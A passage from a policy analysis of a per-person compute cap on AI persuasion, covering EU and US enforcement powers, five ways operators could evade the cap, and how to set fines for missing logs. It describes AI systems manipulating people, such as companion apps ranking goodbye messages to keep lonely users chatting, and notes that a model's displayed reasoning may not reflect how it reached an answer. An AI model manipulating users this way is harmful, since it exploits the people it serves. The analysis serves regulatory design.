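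The limit would also miss choices made in hidden reasoning. A model might weigh ten openings there, with the donor's likely reaction in mind, and then write only one letter. Nothing would count, because the operator hasn't ranked any finished messages. Including the reasoning would close this gap, but an auditor would have to read it to learn its subject, and there is little evidence so far that longer reasoning makes models more persuasive. It may be reasonable to leave reasoning out of a first version and require operators to report the token totals. Firms would look for other gaps, some of them harder to close.

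### The case for a crude ceiling

The revised rule is more accurate than the draft but much easier to argue about. An operator can claim that its users asked for a reaction, that its scorer measures relevance, or that two drafts were really one draft and a revision. A single limit on all person-directed tokens would prevent most of these arguments. The operator would still have to identify the person and separate work about them from other work, but it couldn't avoid the limit by claiming a good motive.

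Regulation F benefits from the same simplicity. A consumer can scroll through their phone to show that a collector called eight times in a week, which is easier to establish than "intent to annoy." The limit also helps collectors, who can program their dialers to stop at seven calls. Because the limits are presumptions, they allow exceptions without making every case depend on them.

A ceiling would also raise the cost of concentrated persuasion, which is currently low. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a run with 16 drafts costs about 49 cents and a search through 1,000 drafts about $25. Both amounts are small for a fundraiser seeking $10,000 from a donor. Under a ceiling, an operator that wanted more influence over that donor would have to pay for a better scorer, better data or a person's time. These cost more, and some of them are easier for an outsider to notice.

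The limit could start high and be lowered later. Meta's first target for sex required 80.6% of ads to have a gap of at most 10%, and eight months later the requirement was 90.2%. Starting at a million tokens would inconvenience fewer tutors while the regulator learned what normal use looked like.

### The case against

Starting with a high limit doesn't solve the problem in the first test, where useful personalization took more computation than persuasion did. A pupil who struggles with fractions, a patient with several illnesses, or a user who writes in a second language may need more modeling than other people. A crude limit would affect them first, while the fundraiser with an efficient search might never reach it.

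People also differ in how much help they want. Regulation F lets a debtor consent to extra calls for a week at a time, and a compute rule could let a user consent to extra modeling on the same terms. But the user's consent would be less informed, because a debtor knows what a call is like, while someone who taps "allow deeper personalization" has very little idea what they have agreed to.

A limit can also encourage operators to use more compute. An operator that now writes one draft per letter may take a limit of four as official approval to write four. With reporting, the regulator could at least tell whether this was happening, provided it had collected some figures before the limit took effect.

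The most serious objection is that the limit would become looser as the technology improved. Setting it in tokens instead of dollars avoids the effect of falling prices but doesn't account for models that do more with each token. If the number of tokens needed for a given persuasive effect halved every year, a limit of 100,000 tokens would allow as much influence after three years as 800,000 tokens allow today.

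A limit on contact counts something that happens to the person, and seven phone calls will probably bother someone about as much in ten years as they do now. The persuasive effect of a given amount of compute keeps changing, so a regulator would have to keep adjusting a compute limit. It could repeat a standard experiment each year with current models and real participants, and reset the limit according to how much computation it took to change their minds. That would be slow and expensive, and a new model could make the result obsolete within months. A ceiling on candidates would hold up somewhat better, but the best of four from a future model could still be more persuasive than the best of 1,000 from a model available today.

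## Enforcing the limit when firms can adapt

No authority can currently make every operator stay under a per-person compute limit. But several can already demand some of the records a limit would depend on, and a few could restrict what a single company does.

| Law or authority | Could it compel records of scorers, drafts or compute? | Could it impose a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the operator has them | On one company, to end a violation |
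| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, from very large platforms | Possibly, to reduce a systemic risk |
| GDPR | Yes, where they involve personal data | It could limit one operator's use of the data |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Through linked enforcement powers, if adopted | No number, but it could ban a design |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Through an order against one company |
| US state laws on chatbots and pricing | Through investigations and lawsuits | Not under the laws discussed below |

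### Investigators in Europe

The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2, 2025, but only to practices that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's AI Office has had exclusive authority over some AI systems since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Office authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office would therefore supervise a companion app that an AI developer runs on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a fundraising application that runs on another company's model.

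The Office can inspect a company remotely or on site, bring in outside auditors, and order the company to give access to its system and explain it. These powers should be enough to find out what a scorer rewards and to obtain any counts of drafts and tokens that the company has kept. The Act explicitly grants access to source code only for high-risk systems, and only after documents and testing have proved insufficient.

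When a national authority suspects a violation by a company that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If operators keep detailed compute logs for only four months, as suggested earlier, the entries could be gone before the Office replies, even though violations remain punishable for five years. As soon as a complaint arrived, the Office would need to use its power to order the company to retain data.

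The Office could also negotiate something like a cap. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding and enforce with fines. A companion app might promise never to compare more than four possible replies when a user says goodbye. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start with technical discussions when it assesses compliance, so a promise like this seems more likely than an imposed limit. The promise would bind only that company, and the Office would first need reasonable grounds to suspect a violation of the Act.

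The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The Commission can demand explanations of their algorithms, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. Auditors, the Commission and researchers could use these powers to learn how a social network ranks messages for each user. The Commission might also accept a per-person limit as a way to reduce a systemic risk. However, a consultancy that writes to 20 donors is far too small to be covered by these rules.

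Data protection authorities can act against the consultancy under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets them demand information, carry out audits, enter premises, and limit or ban an operator's processing of personal data. An authority could plausibly order a charity to stop simulating one donor. An order setting a limit of 20 drafts a week would be more unusual, because the GDPR regulates what operators do with data, not how much computation they use.

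The donor has a simpler remedy under Article 21, an absolute right to object to the use of her data for direct marketing, which can include fundraising, and to any related profiling. Once she objects, the charity's compute limit for that kind of modeling is effectively zero. She can object without proving how many tokens the charity used, but she has to know, or at least suspect, that the modeling is happening.

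### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed new consumer rules on November 11, 2026. Article 10 of the proposal would bar businesses from designing or operating online interfaces in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the ban would apply to every business with an online interface, whereas the similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

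The proposal could matter a good deal for companion apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision." A regulator could then challenge a message that unfairly keeps someone in a chat, even if the person buys nothing. The Commission could also add to a list of banned designs without new legislation, and it might try to include the ranking of goodbye messages by how likely they are to make a user stay. But a hidden ranking is not an obvious feature of an interface, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be questions about how far the Commission can extend the list by itself.

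Personalized persuasion would remain mostly legal under the proposal, which restricts advertising based on profiles when the business is reasonably certain the person is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment favored a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't include it. The proposal also covers only commercial dealings between businesses and consumers, so a charity's request for donations or a political party's letter would probably fall outside it.

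Its enforcement would be stronger than today's. The Commission currently coordinates consumer cases but can't enforce these rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A linked proposal would let the Commission investigate large cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to the proposals, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

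### Investigators in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can order companies to answer questions about their business even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, asking among other things how they make money from users' engagement. It opened further inquiries into AI companies in 2026. The FTC could use similar orders to ask about scorers, numbers of drafts and token counts, although a company can't hand over per-person totals it never calculated.

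An inquiry doesn't restrict anything by itself. To impose something like a cap, the FTC would need a new rule, or a case that ended in an order against one company. Its settlements often last 20 years, and each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. A settlement can also cover models that have already been trained. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

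State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York requires businesses to notify people when an algorithm uses their personal data to set the price they see. Neither law requires compute logs or limits how many drafts or prices a system compares. A lawsuit could still reveal a scorer, because American courts can order each side to hand over relevant evidence.

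Personalized pricing also shows a gap in the revised rule from the previous section. A shop can use a lot of compute to estimate the most that one customer would pay without ranking any generated messages, so the limit on drafts would not apply. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the practice can cause privacy harms, higher prices and discrimination, and laws on those subjects seem a better fit than a wider compute cap.

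A cap in the United States would also have to survive a free speech challenge. Federal courts have blocked laws in California and Hawaii against deceptive AI-generated election media, reasoning that the laws could deter parody and satire. A limit on how many drafts a campaign compares before writing to a voter would restrict how the campaign prepares its speech, even though it wouldn't ban any message. The Constitution protects commercial messages less strongly, so a rule for companion apps and shops would be easier to defend than one for political letters.

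### Five ways around the cap

Operators would have good reason to change their systems once a limit applied. The table assumes the revised rule, which allows at most four candidates per message, 20 candidates a week and 100,000 tokens a week.

| Adaptation | Does the cap still bind? | What evidence remains? | Which other rule could apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search during training and send one draft | No | Training data and earlier versions of the model | A ban on the scoring objective |
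| Use smaller, specialized models | Yes for drafts, less for tokens | The draft log and the scorer | Transparency about scorers |
| Model groups instead of individuals | Only if the rule covers small groups | Group definitions and mailing lists | Privacy and advertising law |
| Divide the work among companies | Yes, if the operator answers for its suppliers | Contracts, invoices and run numbers | A ban on circumvention |
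| Run open models on private hardware | In law, but hardly in practice | Messages, equipment and staff | Bans on manipulation and misuse of data |

Moving the search into training is probably the most attractive option for a large operator. Suppose a company runs the 16-draft search on 100,000 past conversations and trains a model to write the winning drafts on its first attempt. At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, the search costs about $49,000. That is about 5 cents per message if the model goes on to write a million messages, compared with 49 cents for running a new search each time. Companies may do this to save money even without a cap.

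Thresholds for training compute can push developers towards inference, and a cap on inference would push them towards training, so a regulator that limits one needs to monitor the other.

An auditor with access to both versions of the model could estimate how much selection the training had built in. The auditor would generate several thousand messages with the new version and compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to each message to estimate the KL divergence described earlier. This estimate also includes harmless changes, such as learning a charity's house style, so the auditor would still have to examine which past messages the company chose for training and why.

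An operator might also train a small add-on to a model using one donor's letters. A limit on inference would miss this training, even though the resulting model is only about that donor. The rule should count the compute used to train on one person's data toward that person's budget.

Small models would weaken the token limit but not the limit on drafts. In the persuasion run described earlier, the tournament used 21,000 tokens because a language model read every pair of drafts. A simple statistical scorer could rate the drafts without using any language-model tokens. If the operator also used a stored profile, the run would need only the 17,600 tokens used for drafting. Five such runs would fit within 100,000 tokens, compared with two of the original runs. The operator might not lose much persuasiveness, because an 8-billion-parameter model can persuade well when it has a good scorer.

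Group modeling is harder to judge, because the rule should encourage some of it. If a charity stops simulating individual donors and writes one good letter to 4,000 retired teachers, it no longer concentrates on one person. But it could also divide 10,000 donors into 500 groups of 20 and choose from 1,000 drafts for each group. At 2.5 million tokens per group, this would cost about $12,500 in total, or $1.25 per donor. Each donor's equal share would be 125,000 tokens, not far above the weekly limit.

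A regulator could set a minimum group size and count the whole search toward every member's budget if the group is smaller. Each of the 20 donors would then have 1,000 candidates in their record. Mailing lists would be good evidence of group size, because an auditor could see how many people received the same text. The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, and an operator could choose groups just above it.

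If a charity divided the work on a letter among several companies, each company's log could look harmless. One company might profile a donor, a second write the drafts, a third rank them and a fourth post the letter. The rule would have to add up the compute they all used and attribute the total to the charity. Two provisions of the Digital Fairness Act are useful models for this. One would make brands responsible for ensuring, by contract or other means, that the influencers they pay follow the rules. The other would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the act's main digital provisions.

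A supplier could also make predictions before any customer asks for them. If a data company scores every household's likely response to ten kinds of appeal, a charity can buy the scores for a fundraising letter and report no computation of its own. The supplier would have to log its computation too, and its customers would have to record which predictions they bought. Otherwise, a regulator might have to visit dozens of companies to account for the computation behind one letter.

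### Open models on private hardware

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids a provider's token counts. It can also fine-tune the model, which, as Ansari points out, removes built-in controls such as a tendency to refuse manipulative requests. Controls outside the model can remain in place, but only if the operator's requests pass through someone else's service.

Modest hardware is enough. At 2,000 tokens a second, a machine could search through 1,000 drafts in about 21 minutes, and complete one such search for each of 20 donors in about seven hours. An operator that rented a machine instead might also go unnoticed. Ansari reports proposals to have cloud companies keep records and verify compliance, but notes that rules designed for a few long training jobs would have to handle huge numbers of small requests.

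The cap would still legally apply to this operator, as would most other rules. The AI Act exempts many free, open-source AI systems from its duties, but not from its ban on manipulation. The GDPR applies to a charity's use of personal data whether the model runs in a cloud or on the charity's own computer. But the regulator would lose the independent record. It would have to start from the letters, a complaint or an employee, and then inspect the machine before anyone erased it.

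Restricting open models to protect a per-person budget would do more harm than good. Researchers, small companies and people who want privacy have good reasons to run models on their own machines, and copies already downloaded would remain in use. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting access to open-weight models without matching controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

### Large platforms and covert campaigns

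A large consumer platform is much easier to regulate. It has a known owner, an office, income to pay fines from, and thousands of employees who might report violations. It usually measures its own computation to control costs. Auditors can open accounts on it, and its users return every day, so a missing log entry today doesn't prevent an investigation next month.

A covert influence operation has few of these weaknesses. Its operators hide who they are, may work for a foreign government, and can use stolen accounts and open models. A compute rule won't make them keep an honest log, and a regulator can't ask them how many drafts they compared if it can't identify them. Even the Zurich experiment, run by a small academic team with far fewer resources than a state, was over before the researchers told the community's moderators about it.

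A per-person budget makes sense mainly as a consumer protection rule for companies that deal with the same people over time. It could restrain a companion app that profits from keeping lonely users in conversation, or a shop that rehearses sales pitches overnight. It should not be presented as a defense against election interference. Model providers and social networks are better placed to find and close accounts used for interference, and they can do so without knowing how much computation each message took.

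A cap that covered political messages would limit a law-abiding party's search for persuasive letters but not a covert campaign's. Many campaign rules, such as spending limits, have the same drawback, and that is not a reason to exempt lawful parties from them. But the benefit of limiting lawful parties' persuasion would have to be enough on its own to justify the cap. This and the free speech problem are good reasons to begin with commercial platforms.

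### Investigating and punishing violations

Test accounts are the best starting point because they don't depend on the operator's cooperation. EU rules on product inspections already let authorities obtain products under a false identity, and the amended AI Act gives the AI Office the same power. If a companion app left a random 2% of its users out of its log, an auditor with 150 test accounts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing. If the app left out only its biggest spenders, an auditor using ordinary test accounts could miss the omissions.

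When a test account reveals a discrepancy, the authority should order the company to preserve its records before asking detailed questions. Document demands can then uncover what a test can't, such as an experiment in which the company compared two goodbye messages and kept the one that lost fewer users. These documents may be more candid than a purpose label written for a regulator, because employees wrote them for colleagues. Records of a model's reasoning are less reliable, since *The Inference Gap* warns that the reasoning a model displays doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

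Code inspection can resolve what the documents leave unclear, but it requires experts, who are scarce, and it exposes trade secrets. It works best when the auditor already knows which scorer or scheduled job to examine. The AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it when they no longer need it. For a compute audit, that would usually mean examining the code and the counts before reading anybody's conversations.

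Whistleblowers can show the authority where to look. EU law protects employees and contractors from retaliation if they report violations of the AI Act, and lets them go directly to an authority. A new rule on compute logs would need to extend the same protection to people who report violations of it, since a missing log entry might not violate the AI Act.

Fines for missing records could do more to make a cap work than fines for exceeding it. An operator that has broken the limit can choose between keeping the evidence and deleting it. If deletion brings a smaller fine, honest logging is a bad decision for that operator. To avoid this, the rule needs

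fine for missing records > fine for excess ÷ chance of noticing the gap.

If the fine for exceeding the limit is €1 million and auditors notice a quarter of the gaps in firms' records, the fine for missing records has to be more than €4 million.

The AI Act's maximum fines are lower for withholding or falsifying records than for the manipulation those records could reveal. The limits are 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited manipulation, 3% for ignoring the AI Office's order to keep or produce records, and 1% for giving it incorrect or misleading information. (Fixed amounts apply instead when they are higher.) For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that is €70 million, €30 million and €10 million. The Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate, or about €137,000 a day here. At that rate, the daily penalties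 would take more than nine months to cover the €40 million difference between the first two fines, and they would not restore deleted logs.

Counting missing records against the operator would also help. If a donor received a letter and the log has no entry for it, the operator would have to show that it hadn't exceeded the limit. This is fairer than asking the donor to prove how many drafts existed, which only the operator could have known. The rule doesn't help with an overnight simulation that never produced a message.

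Heavy fines for gaps in their logs would be unfair to operators whose software occasionally fails, so the rule would need to allow a few. If a large charity's log is missing a few records at random, the cause is probably technical, but the rule shouldn't allow the same number of gaps if they all concern the charity's wealthiest donor.

Fines based on turnover may not deter the smallest operators. The AI Act caps fines for small companies at a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. A consultancy with a turnover of €300,000 could pay at most €21,000 for prohibited manipulation, and two or three successful fundraising appeals to rich donors might bring in more than that. An order to delete the scorer and the donor profiles, like the one in the Everalbum settlement, would probably hurt it more.
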